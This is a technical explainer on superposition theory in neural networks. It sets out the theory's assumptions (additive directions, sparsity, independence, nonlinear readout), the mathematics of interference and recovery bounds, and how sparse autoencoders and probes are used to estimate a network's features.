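# The assumptions of superposition theory and the evidence for them in trained neural networks

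## What does superposition theory claim, and what does it assume?

Superposition is a way for a neural network to represent several properties of an input along directions that are not at right angles to one another, while still allowing the value of each property to be recovered. It is of interest mainly because it would let part of a network represent more properties than that part has dimensions. The theory grew out of a puzzle about single neurons.

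Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations, with one number per neuron. A network would be easier to understand if each neuron responded to one recognisable thing, and some neurons do. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They looked for something common to all three and found nothing. Images generated to excite the neuron contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts.

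Elsewhere in the same network, one layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer spreads the car signal across a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs, instead of passing it to another car neuron. Olah and colleagues called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, because a later layer can still tell whether a car or a dog is present as long as the two do not appear together.

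*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) turned this suggestion into a theory. In this theory, a network has more properties worth representing than it has neurons. It represents each property as its own direction in activation space, with slight overlaps between the directions. Neurons are polysemantic because there are too few for each property to have its own.

### Features, directions and interference

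For each input, a layer of m neurons produces m numbers, which together form its activation vector h, a point in m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. It has a value f_i on each input, which is zero when the property is absent. The feature direction w_i is the vector that feature i adds to h, scaled by f_i. With n features,

h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + … + f_n w_n.

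A feature direction may coincide with a single neuron, but it need not.

The word "feature" has no agreed definition beyond this. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. Counting any function of the input as a feature seemed too broad, since "cat plus car" would be as valid a feature as "cat". Counting only properties that people understand seemed too narrow, since a network that predicts protein structure might use chemistry nobody has described yet. They settled, loosely, on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They concede that this definition helps little with features that researchers have observed or hypothesized only in superposition, which are the features the theory is about.

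A two-dimensional example shows what happens when feature directions are not all at right angles. Suppose first that there are two features, whose directions have length 1 and are at right angles. We read feature 1 by taking the inner product of h with w_1, which gives exactly f_1, whatever the value of feature 2. Suppose instead that there are five features, whose directions have length 1 and are evenly spaced 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions is their inner product, which here equals the cosine of the angle between them. It is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for directions two places apart. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, its own reading is 1, but the readings are 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the remaining two features, although all four are absent.

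These false contributions are called interference. Here they do little harm, because a rule that ignores every reading below one half would give the right answer. The rule can fail when two features are active. If features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, each has a reading of 0.19, while feature 2, which is absent, has a reading of 0.62, so no threshold can separate the active features from the absent one. The scheme works only if few features are active at once, a condition called sparsity.

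Researchers used sparse sums of overlapping directions before the work on polysemantic neurons. Olshausen and Field (1997), in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, used one to model the visual cortex. Their code had more elements than the input had effective dimensions, and they pointed out that such a code cannot respond to images in a purely linear way. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies when one can recover a sparse vector from fewer measurements than it has entries. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argued that the vector a language model assigns to "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of the vectors that the garment, the drawn match and the physical act would each have as separate words. They then expressed each word vector as a combination of a few directions from a shared set of about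 2,000. In the web version of their paper, Elhage and colleagues call this the earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that they know of. The parallel is loose because the vector for "tie" always contains all its senses, in proportion to how often each occurs, whereas the features present in an activation vector change with the input.

### The toy model

Nobody knows in advance what the features in a trained network are, so Elhage and colleagues built an example with known features. They generated feature values at random and trained a very small network to compress them into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them.

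The input is a vector f of n feature values. A matrix W, with m rows and n columns, compresses it to h = Wf. Column i of W is the feature direction w_i. The network then multiplies h by the transpose of the same matrix, adds a bias b_i for each feature, and replaces negative results with zero, an operation that goes by the name ReLU:

output = ReLU(WᵀWf + b).

For a single feature this works out as

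output_i = ReLU( ‖w_i‖² f_i + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ f_j + b_i ).

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, weighted by an importance I_i that the experimenters assign to each feature:

L = Σ_f Σ_i I_i (f_i − output_i)².

In the training data, each feature is zero with probability S and is otherwise drawn uniformly from [0, 1]. Most of the experiments use the same S for every feature, so the number of active features k averages (1 − S)n, though it varies from input to input. Using Wᵀ for the readout forces the network to read each feature along the direction in which it wrote it, even if another direction would pick up less interference.

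As a control, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU. However sparse the data were, this network gave the m most important features orthogonal directions and dropped the rest. The network with the ReLU did the same on dense data, but it represented more features as S rose. With five features and two dimensions, it represented two features when the data were dense, four at S = 0.8 and all five at S = 0.9, where the directions formed a pentagon. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI wrote their own code from a draft of the paper and reproduced the basic results. Superposition can therefore occur in a small network, but Elhage and colleagues said it was "very unclear" how much of this carries over to large ones.

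"Toy Models of Superposition" bases its synthetic data on three "major assumptions". The first is that features are sparse. Most positions in an image contain no dog head, for example, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King. The second is that there are more useful features than neurons, since a language model might benefit from representing every person ever mentioned in writing. The third is that features vary in importance. A floppy-ear detector is very useful to a classifier that must tell dog breeds apart, while other features barely change its accuracy.

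### What counts as superposition

Elhage and colleagues write that superposition "simply means that there are more features than dimensions". Their formal criterion is that the matrix WᵀW has no inverse. If this criterion is applied to all the features in the data, every toy model with more features than dimensions meets it, including the control without a ReLU, which they cite as a case without superposition. The criterion makes sense only for the features that the network represents, so it needs a test for whether the network represents a feature.

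Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, supply such a test. On their definition, a network represents a set of features in superposition if two conditions hold:

- Interference: for every feature i in the set there is another feature j in the set with ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ ≠ 0.
- Recoverability: there is a single decoder, meaning a function from activation vectors to feature values, that achieves R_i² ≥ 1 − ε for every feature in the set.

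Here R_i² is the share of f_i's variance that the decoder accounts for, and ε is a tolerance chosen beforehand. A feature is in linear superposition if some linear decoder meets the tolerance, and in non-linear superposition if only non-linear decoders do.

Whether features appear recoverable from a layer can depend on the choice of decoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with two features and one dimension. Each feature independently has value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and their directions are +1 and −1, so h = f_1 − f_2. A ReLU decoder reads the first feature from h and the second from −h. It errs only when both features are active, because they cancel and it outputs 0 for both. Its R² is 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.99 when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder has an R² of one half, however rare the features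 are. A researcher who tested this layer with only a linear probe might conclude that it represents neither feature well.

The definition does not require more features than dimensions. If a plane contains only two features, with directions 60 degrees apart, they satisfy the definition, and a linear decoder recovers both perfectly. This is superposition in a weak sense. The strong case, with more recoverable features than dimensions, would explain why a network has too few neurons to give each feature its own.

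The definition also distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, which people often treat as the same thing. Shi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two neurons that each represent one feature. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But the two directions are still at right angles, and the inner product of h with either direction still returns its feature exactly, so the features don't interfere and are not in superposition.

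Neurons can also become polysemantic through the computation they perform, without superposition or rotation. A network can multiply two inputs x and y by computing (x + y)² and (x − y)² and taking a quarter of the difference. Neurons that help compute those squares respond to both inputs, even though there are only two inputs to represent. Conversely, a layer can have superposition without polysemantic neurons. The coordinates of a word vector, for example, have no special role, and nobody expects one of them to stand for a single property. Polysemanticity is thus an observation about one coordinate of the activations, and superposition is one possible explanation for it.

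### The assumptions behind the theory

The theory needs more than the three assumptions that Elhage and colleagues list. Their set-up and the arguments around it contain several others. Varying importance matters less for what follows because it affects which features get a direction, while the other assumptions determine whether the directions can share a space at all. The table gives the exact form of seven assumptions and the kind of statement each one is.

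| Assumption | Exact statement | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, one-dimensional directions | h = Σ_i f_i w_i, with one number f_i and one fixed vector w_i per feature | Modelling choice about the network |
| More features than dimensions | n > m | Modelling choice about the data; how many features get a direction is a result of training |
| Equal length | ‖w_i‖ = 1 for every feature that the network represents | Convention in most of the mathematics; approximate result of training in the toy model |
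| Small overlap | ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ lies between −ε and ε whenever i ≠ j | Result of training, where it holds |
| Sparse activity | Each f_i is nonzero with a small probability 1 − S, so k is far smaller than n | Modelling choice about the data |
| Independence | The value of one feature carries no information about the values of the others | Modelling choice about the data |
| Nonlinear readout | A nonlinear step, such as a ReLU with a negative bias, removes the interference | The ReLU is a modelling choice about the network; the negative bias is a result of training |

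The toy model is additive by construction. For a trained network, additivity is an empirical claim called the linear representation hypothesis. Prieto and colleagues state it as an approximation, in which h is close to the weighted sum of feature directions for typical inputs. Elhage and colleagues support the hypothesis by arguing that most of a network's computation is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if that feature has a direction. They also note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be, which makes the claim harder to test.

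The length of a feature's direction can be a matter of convention, because doubling every value of the feature and halving the length of its direction leaves h unchanged. If the features have no natural scale, one can therefore set every length to 1. Arora and colleagues do this and let the coefficients represent size. In the toy model, length has a meaning because the data fix the scale, with active values between 0 and 1. Training gave the represented features squared lengths near 1 and left the others near 0. In a real network, the typical size of the whole contribution f_i w_i can differ between features, and no choice of convention can make those sizes equal. Some bounds on interference hold only for directions of equal length.

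The argument for small overlap is geometric. An m-dimensional space has at most m mutually orthogonal directions, but the number of directions whose pairwise cosines all stay below a fixed ε grows exponentially with m. However, the toy model doesn't enforce small overlaps. Training penalises errors in the output, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero, so two features with exactly opposite directions (an overlap of −1) cause errors only when both are active. Small toy models often contain such pairs, so the expectation that features are nearly orthogonal in wide layers needs to be checked.

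Sparsity and independence are both properties of the data, and neither implies the other. Fur, ears and eyes may each be rare across a collection of photographs and still appear together in every picture of an animal. If features are independent, k stays fairly close to its average. When features tend to occur together, some inputs have far more active features than average, and interference accumulates on those inputs. Elhage and colleagues knew that independence was a simplification. They ran further experiments with features that always or never occur together, and wrote that superposition in real networks is almost certainly not the uniform kind, in which all features are independent, equally sparse and equally important.

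*Toy Models of Superposition* includes a ReLU in its model because a real network passes a feature through an activation function whenever it computes with it. The model learned its negative biases during training on sparse data. In the wheel with five spokes, a bias of −0.31 sets the outputs for an active feature's neighbours to zero, but it also lowers the output for a true value of 1 to 0.69 and reduces any true value below 0.31 to zero. The trained networks partly compensated by lengthening the directions.

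Prieto and colleagues accept that a ReLU can remove harmful interference, but they argue that some interference is helpful. When features are correlated, a network can arrange their directions so that features that tend to occur together raise each other's readings. For example, the word "December" then helps to reconstruct "Christmas". If the correlations are strong enough, a linear readout recovers the features, and little harmful interference remains for a ReLU to remove. How much a nonlinear readout helps therefore depends partly on whether the features are independent.

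## What does each assumption do in the mathematics?

Most of the mathematics of superposition concerns a single operation, which is recovering one feature's value from the activation vector h. A linear readout takes the inner product of h with a fixed vector r_i, the readout vector for feature i. Since h is a sum of feature directions, the result splits into two parts:

⟨r_i, h⟩ = ⟨r_i, w_i⟩ f_i + Σ_{j≠i} ⟨r_i, w_j⟩ f_j.

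The first part is the signal and the second is the interference. The toy model uses the feature's own direction as its readout vector, and much of the theory does the same. Setting r_i = w_i and dividing by ‖w_i‖², so that a feature active on its own reads at its true value, gives

reading_i = f_i + Σ_{j≠i} (‖w_j‖ / ‖w_i‖) cos θ_ij f_j,

where θ_ij is the angle between the two directions. Length enters through the ratio in front. If w_j is ten times as long as w_i, feature j disturbs feature i ten times as much as it would at equal length, and feature i disturbs feature j a tenth as much. Equal lengths make the ratio 1. Small overlap keeps each cosine small, and sparsity leaves at most k terms in the sum. Additivity is what allowed the split in the first place. If h also contains something that the features do not account for, Shi and colleagues add a third term for it, and no assumption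 about overlap or sparsity limits that term.

This section uses one example throughout. A layer has m = 4,096 dimensions and represents n = 1,000,000 features, each along a unit vector. On each input, k = 50 features are active, each with value 1, and the rest are 0.

### How many directions fit

Only 4,096 directions in this layer can be mutually orthogonal, but far more can be nearly so. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives a short proof. Each coordinate of each direction is +1/√m or −1/√m, chosen by a coin toss. The overlap of two such directions is the number of coordinates where their signs agree, minus the number where they disagree, divided by m. Agreements and disagreements mostly cancel, so a typical overlap has size 1/√m, which is 1/64 for m = 4,096. The probability that an overlap exceeds μ in absolute value is at most 2 exp(−mμ²/2).

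There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the probability that at least one pair has an overlap above μ is less than n² exp(−mμ²/2). If this bound is at most 1, some set of coin tosses produces n directions whose overlaps all stay within μ. This holds for every n up to exp(mμ²/4), which is exponential in m.

The constant in the exponent greatly affects the number of directions. With m = 4,096, the argument yields about 28,000 directions when the coherence μ (the largest absolute overlap) is 0.1 and about 6 × 10¹⁷ when it is 0.2. A million directions fit with a coherence just under 0.12.

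A limit in the other direction comes from Lloyd Welch's bound, which holds for every arrangement of n unit-length directions. The matrix WᵀW lists all their overlaps. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are nonzero because the directions lie in m dimensions. The sum of the squared eigenvalues is smallest when the m nonzero ones are equal, so it is at least n²/m. This sum also equals the sum of all the squared entries of the matrix. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal leaves at least n(n − m)/m for the squared overlaps, spread over n(n − 1) entries. The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the root of the average square, so

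μ ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

In the example, this floor is 0.0156. When n is much larger than m, the floor is close to 1/√m, and adding more features hardly raises it.

A set of directions reaches the floor only if every pair has the same absolute overlap and the set covers all dimensions evenly. Mathematicians call such a set an equiangular tight frame, and few combinations of n and m allow one. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses a classical result that 1/μ must be an odd whole number unless n is m + 1 or 2m. Here 1/μ would be 64.13, so no arrangement of exactly a million directions reaches the floor.

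The average overlap is much easier to reduce than the maximum. Random directions have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, which in the example is only 0.4 percent above the smallest possible value, the floor. Being close to the floor is therefore no evidence that training has arranged the directions well. In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) checked seven random sets, using the best linear readout for each, and all seven came within 0.05 percent of the floor.

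### Worst-case and typical interference

Small overlaps between pairs of features can still add up to large interference, because a reading collects interference from all the active features together. If k features are active and their values lie between −1 and 1, the total interference is at most k times the coherence. With 50 active features and a coherence at the Welch floor, this bound is 50 × 0.0156 = 0.78. A threshold at one half reliably tells 0 from 1 only if interference stays below one half, so the bound doesn't guarantee a correct reading. It would do so only if the coherence were below 0.01, which requires at least about 10,000 dimensions by the Welch bound and about 553,000 with the coin-tossing construction.

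The bound assumes that all 50 overlaps are as large as possible and have the same sign. If the directions are random and the input is chosen independently of them, positive and negative overlaps partly cancel, and fifty terms of typical size 1/64 add up to about √50/64 = 0.11. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the typical size of the sum as √(k/m), which grows with the square root of k, while the worst case grows in proportion to k.

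Even at 0.11, about three absent features have readings above one half on an average input, because there are a million readings. Raising the threshold from one half to 0.6 removes nearly all of these errors and rarely loses an active feature, so all million readings fall on the correct side on about 97 percent of inputs. The best threshold is above the midpoint because absent features far outnumber active ones.

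Li and colleagues give the exact width at which such thresholds begin to work. For random Gaussian directions and a uniformly random set of active features, a common threshold gets every feature right with probability approaching 1 if m exceeds

k (√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))²

by any fixed percentage, and with probability approaching 0 if m falls short by one. The result is a limit for large k and n/k, so for particular numbers it is a rough guide. Computing new features from the stored ones, such as whether two are active together, has a separate and generally higher cost.

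The table applies these formulas to the example and to a denser case with 1,000 active features.

| With m = 4,096 and n = 1,000,000 | k = 50 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bound, coherence at the Welch floor | 0.78 | 15.6 |
| Typical interference, random directions | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| Absent features that read above one half | about 3 | about 156,000 |
| Width at which a threshold gets every feature right | about 3,200 | about 80,500 |

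With 1,000 active features, no threshold separates the active features from the absent ones well. Raising it to 1 would still let in about 21,000 absent features and would miss half of the active ones. The directions and their overlaps are the same in both columns, which differ only in sparsity.

The typical figures also depend on independence, in two ways. First, the number of active features must stay near its average. Suppose that one input in twenty activates 1,000 features and the others activate none. The average is still 50, but every input that activates any features belongs in the right-hand column. Second, the signs of the overlaps must be unrelated to which features occur together. In a random arrangement of a million directions, if the 50 features that overlap most positively with a given feature are active together, the interference is about 3.2, or 29 times the typical amount.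 Data in which related features occur together and also point in similar directions would produce such inputs.

### What a nonlinear step adds

The readings above were linear, but the threshold was not. How much the threshold contributes depends on how one measures success. Prieto and colleagues require a decoder to account for nearly all of a feature's variance. Feature 1 in the example is active on one input in 20,000, so its variance is about 0.00005. The interference has a variance of k/m, about 0.012, which is 244 times as large. A linear reading of the feature is wrong by only 0.11 on a typical input, but it fails this criterion because nearly all of its variance comes from interference on inputs where the feature is 0.

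No other linear readout does much better. Writing n features into m dimensions and reading them out linearly multiplies the feature vector by an n × n matrix of rank at most m. A perfect readout would require the identity matrix, which has rank n. For uncorrelated features of equal variance, Shi and colleagues show that the total squared error is at least n − m times the variance of one feature. The R² values of all the features therefore add up to at most m, so their average is at most m/n, or 0.4 percent in the example.

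If we subtract 0.6 from each reading, use a ReLU to set negative results to zero, and multiply by 2.5 so that a true value of 1 comes out as 1 again, the R² becomes about 0.93. The ReLU removes the interference from nearly all the inputs on which the feature is absent. The remaining error is on the few inputs where the feature is present, and the multiplication enlarges it.

When one dimension stores two features as h = f_1 − f_2, and each feature has the value 1 with probability p, the variance of h is 2p(1 − p). Half of that variance comes from each feature, so a linear readout of h can reach an R² of at most 1/2 for either one. A ReLU readout can exceed this limit. Making the features rarer shrinks both contributions equally and leaves the linear limit at 1/2. The two linear R² values add up to 1, the number of dimensions. Storing only one feature gives R² values of 1 and 0, which have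 the same total, so a linear readout gains nothing from sharing. This agrees with the toy model without a ReLU, whose features never shared dimensions.

The ReLU readout makes an error only when both features are active, so each feature's mean squared error is p². Dividing by the variance, p(1 − p), gives the unexplained share of the variance, p/(1 − p), which falls from 1 at p = 0.5 to 0.11 at p = 0.1. The total squared error is 2p², compared with p for storing one feature and always outputting 0 for the other, so sharing a dimension gives a lower error whenever p is below one half. Sparsity helps because two rarely active features are even more rarely active together. In a different toy model, with a quadratic loss, the fourth moment of the features' values determines whether they share dimensions.

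Some combinations of active features can't be recovered by any readout. Three unit-length directions in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, have pairwise overlaps of −1/2, which in size is the Welch floor for three directions in two dimensions. If one feature is active with value t, the readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a ReLU recovers all three values exactly without a bias. If two are active with value 1, their readings are 1/2 each and the third is −1, so the ReLU finds the right features but halves their values. If all three are active with value 1, the directions cancel and h is zero, just as when none is active, so no decoder can tell these two inputs apart.

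Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the same triangle to store colours, with one direction each for red, green and blue. Adding equal amounts of all three doesn't move the stored point, so a dark red and a salmon pink share a point. Allowing only colours that mix at most two of the three gives each colour its own point, but excludes salmon and white. Sparsity restricts a network's inputs in a similar way. Whenever n exceeds m, some nonzero combination of feature values cancels to zero, and recovery is possible only if no two inputs that occur differ by such a combination.

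### The recovery theorems

A theorem from compressed sensing makes this requirement precise. If every input has at most k nonzero values, two inputs differ in at most 2k places, so the directions must not map any combination of up to 2k features close to zero. The usual condition requires the squared length of Wf to stay between 1 − δ and 1 + δ times the squared length of f, for every f with at most 2k nonzero entries. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states the result with its sharpest constant, which is that if δ is below 1/√2, the true f has the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed h, and a standard optimisation finds it exactly. Random directions meet the condition with high probability once m is at least some constant times k log(n/k).

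Li and colleagues cite a more precise width of about 2k ln(n/k) for typical non-negative inputs and random directions. This is about 1,000 for 50 active features, well below the 4,096 available, but about 13,800 for 1,000 active features, well above it. So both this optimisation and the threshold fail in the table's dense case.

Compressed sensing solves a new optimisation problem for every input, whereas a neuron in the next layer applies the same weights every time. Garg and colleagues asked what width a fixed linear readout needs if its error must stay below ε on every feature, for every input with at most k nonzero values between −1 and 1. The designer may choose both the feature directions and the readout vectors. The coin-tossing construction with coherence ε/k shows that a width of order k² log n / ε² is enough. For fixed ε, a width of order (k²/log k) log(n/k) is necessary. The width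 needed for linear readout therefore grows almost quadratically in k, while the width needed for compressed sensing grows in proportion to k. Both widths depend on n only through its logarithm, so the number of features can still be exponential in the width.

The proof of the lower bound on m starts from the n × n matrix with entries ⟨r_i, w_j⟩, which has rank at most m and diagonal entries near 1. A lemma of Noga Alon's implies that a low-rank matrix with such a diagonal must have a large off-diagonal entry. Garg and colleagues apply the lemma to every sufficiently large subset of the features and find that, if m is too small, each subset contains a pair with |⟨r_i, w_j⟩| > ε/k. Turán's theorem, which concerns the number of edges in a graph, then implies that some readout vector has at least 2k overlaps of that size. At least k of these share a sign, and an input that activates exactly k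 of the corresponding features makes the reading wrong by more than ε. The argument requires ε to be larger than √(5k³/n), which is 0.79 in the worked example, so the lower bound describes how the required m grows but does not settle the minimum m for that example.

This theorem is consistent with the limit on R² because Garg and colleagues count a reading as successful if it is off by less than ε, even if the feature is nearly always absent and the reading is nearly always slightly wrong.

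Adding a ReLU and a bias does not remove the quadratic width requirement. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and the output is positive exactly when the feature is active. Because a ReLU never reverses the order of two readings, a threshold on the linear reading alone must separate the same inputs. Garg and colleagues show that such a threshold needs the same order of width to work on every input with up to k active features, provided that k is below √n.

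Recovery needs fewer dimensions if it doesn't have to work for every input. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) fixes the set of active features and draws the directions at random. A width of (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ) then keeps all the errors below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. For an error of one half and a failure probability of one percent, the example would need about 7,600 dimensions. This is more than the 3,200 from the formula of Li and colleagues, because Vompa's bound is a guarantee with slack, but far fewer than the 553,000 of the worst-case construction.

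Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove both kinds of result for the toy model's readout, ReLU(WᵀWf + b), when feature values are 0 or 1. They require only that the output be positive for exactly the active features. In the random version, they assume that each feature is active independently with probability k/n, and that the directions have unit length, cover all dimensions evenly, and have coherence far below 1/log n. Recovery then succeeds with high probability for any k well below m/log n. One part of the bias sets the threshold at one half, and the other cancels the average interference. The constants are conservative. At the size of the worked example, with coherence at the Welch floor and a one percent chance of failure, the guarantee covers an average of about 16 active features.

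For worst-case inputs, they give a test that can be done by hand. For each feature i, it adds two amounts: the most that k other features can add to the feature's reading when it is absent, and the most that k − 1 other features can subtract from the reading when it is present. Some bias works for every input with up to k active features exactly when this sum is less than ‖w_i‖² for every i. For the toy model's pentagon with k = 2, the amounts are 0.62 and 0.81, which sum to more than 1, so the test allows only one active feature at a time. The triangle passes at k = 2 but fails at k = 3.

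For equiangular tight frames with n larger than m + 1, the largest safe k is about 1/(2μ), which has order √m. For random Gaussian directions, it lies between orders √(m/log n) and √m. In one illustration of the gap between worst-case and typical inputs, 50 features are stored in 25 dimensions with every overlap equal to 1/7 in size. This guarantees recovery for any three active features, but the ReLU also recovers all the active features in the plotted input, which has six.

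### Directions and readout vectors

So far, small overlap has mostly meant that feature directions are nearly orthogonal. But in the formula at the start of the section, interference depends on ⟨r_i, w_j⟩, the overlap between one feature's readout vector and another feature's direction. This can be small even when the directions themselves overlap a great deal.

A linear readout can recover a feature exactly even when the feature's direction overlaps with another's. For example, let w_1 = (1, 0) and w_2 = (1/2, √3/2), which are 60 degrees apart and have inner product 1/2. The readout vector r_1 = (1, −1/√3) has inner product 1 with w_1 and 0 with w_2, so applying it to f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 returns f_1, whatever the value of f_2.

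With more features than dimensions the interference cannot vanish entirely, but Garg and colleagues show that the directions can still be strongly correlated. They start with nearly orthogonal unit vectors c_1, …, c_n and two further ones, a and b, and set

w_i = c_i + λa and r_i = c_i + λb.

Every feature direction now contains the same large component along a, which has little effect on the readings because a and b are nearly orthogonal. With λ = 3, any two feature directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, as do any two readout vectors, while a feature's direction and its own readout vector have a cosine similarity of about 0.1. The readings remain accurate at a width of order k² log n, though with a larger constant.

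This freedom requires longer vectors. In the construction with λ = 3, all the vectors have length about 3.2. Garg and colleagues prove that if all directions and readout vectors have length close to 1 and the permitted error is close to 0, then each readout vector must nearly coincide with its feature's direction, and different features must have nearly orthogonal directions. Near-orthogonality therefore follows from accurate linear reading combined with limits on length, not from accurate reading alone. Longer readout vectors can also amplify whatever h contains besides the features.

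Choosing the readout vectors separately does not lower the Welch floor, either. Borobia and colleagues prove that if each readout vector has inner product 1 with its own feature's direction, the mean squared value of ⟨r_i, w_j⟩ over all other pairs is at least (n − m)/(m(n − 1)), the same bound as before. Without the condition on the inner product, the interference can fall below this floor, but only because the signals shrink too. In the triangle, shrinking the readout vectors to a tenth of their length reduces the largest interference from 1/2 to 1/20, and rescaling the signals to full size brings it back to 1/2.

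A high cosine similarity between two feature directions in a trained network does not prove that the features interfere when a later layer reads them, because the layer may read them along different vectors. Sparse autoencoders, models trained to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions, learn one set of vectors for reading features and another for writing them. Garg and colleagues say this difference explains some of the confusion over which set contains the "true" feature directions.

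| Assumption | Result that uses it | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, one-dimensional directions | The split into signal and interference, and every recovery theorem above | Readings contain a further term that overlap and sparsity do not limit |
| More features than dimensions | The Welch floor | With n ≤ m the floor disappears, since all directions can be orthogonal |
| Equal length | The bound of k times coherence | Interference grows with the ratio of lengths, so a long direction can drown out a short one |
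| Small overlap | The same bound, and recovery with a ReLU | A few active features are enough to cause errors, unless separate readout vectors avoid the overlap |
| Sparse activity | Compressed sensing, and all linear and ReLU recovery | Different inputs can produce the same h, and typical interference approaches the size of the signal |
| Independence | Typical interference of √(k/m), and ReLU recovery of random inputs | Interference can grow with k instead of √k; with correlated features it can also help, and the R² values of a linear readout can add up to more than m |
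| Nonlinear readout | R² near 1 for two rare features in one dimension; width k log(n/k) with optimisation | For uncorrelated features of equal variance, the R² values add up to at most m |

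## How can the assumptions be tested when the features are unknown?

The mathematics of superposition starts from a given set of feature directions. In a trained network, researchers can observe the weights and activation vectors, but they have no list of the features. To test whether feature directions have equal length, or how much they overlap, a researcher must first decide which vectors to measure, and that choice can determine the answer. For example, if a method finds directions by assuming that few features are active at once, its output is poor evidence for that assumption.

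### Stand-ins for the unknown features

Researchers work with four kinds of stand-in: labelled properties, vocabulary tokens, synthetic features and the latents of sparse autoencoders.

The oldest approach uses labelled properties. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that predicts a label from a layer's activations. Between 2016 and 2019, researchers probed networks for properties such as syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence length (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). A successful probe shows that the layer contains the information, but not that later layers use it or that the network gives the property its own direction.

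Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a whole labelled dictionary for one task. They gave the language model GPT-2 Small sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go to a store and John gives a book to someone, so the right completion is "Mary". Three attributes describe each sentence: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first. The vector for each attribute value is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the average over all sentences. To test these vectors, they edited the model's activations by subtracting the vector for an attribute's old value and adding the vector for a new one. In more than 80 percent of cases, the model then made the same prediction as when they inserted activations from a sentence that had the new value. The vectors therefore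 affect the model's behaviour as expected, but people chose the attributes, and a different set might fit equally well.

Vocabulary tokens are the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes. They form a complete list of known properties, and each has its own vector in the model's embedding matrix, so researchers can measure the vectors' lengths and overlaps directly. Their use is limited because exactly one token occupies each position, which makes sparsity at the input trivial, and because a token's vector may combine several features, as Arora and colleagues argued for the word "tie".

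Researchers can test a method for finding features on synthetic data, where they choose the features' directions and values and so can check every answer. These tests provide no direct evidence about trained networks.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are popular because they need neither labels nor a list of features in advance. However, Shi and colleagues call the output of SAEs an estimate of a network's features.

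### What a sparse autoencoder builds in

An SAE is a small network that researchers train to reconstruct another network's activations. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used 8 billion activation vectors from a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model. Their SAE has an encoder, which assigns a value z_j to each of N latents, and a decoder, which adds up one vector d_j per latent:

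z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = b_dec + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + z_N d_N.

Here ĥ is the reconstruction of h, W_enc is the encoder's weight matrix, and b_enc and b_dec are biases. Training adjusts the weights, biases and dictionary vectors to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z_1 + z_2 + … + z_N).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active. Every d_j must have length 1, because otherwise training could halve the penalty without changing ĥ by halving every z_j and doubling every d_j. Some later designs replace the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. A TopK SAE keeps only a set number of the largest latents on each input, and a BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a batch of inputs as a whole.

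The formula for ĥ is the additive model of superposition theory, with latents in place of features and an added constant. Several of the theory's assumptions are therefore part of the design:

- Each latent has one fixed direction. A feature that needs two dimensions, or that follows a curve, can appear only as several latents.
- All dictionary vectors have the same length.
- The researcher controls L0, the average number of active latents, through λ or the budget. If L0 is too low, an SAE can even merge separate features, as *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) proves for a two-feature example.
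- The researcher also chooses N. Bricken and colleagues tried dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents, and a dictionary with more latents than dimensions does not show that the network has more features than dimensions.
- A standard SAE is trained on one layer. If the network spreads a feature over several layers, no single latent can capture all of it.

Bricken and colleagues looked for a sparse dictionary with more vectors than neurons because they already expected superposition. They took no position on whether features are real components of a model or a convenient description after the fact.

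An SAE's design does not determine every outcome. The SAE may reconstruct the activations badly. Its training also does not use a latent's effects on the network's output, so Bricken and colleagues could use those effects as a separate check. The loss does not fix the overlaps between dictionary vectors either, although training may bias them.

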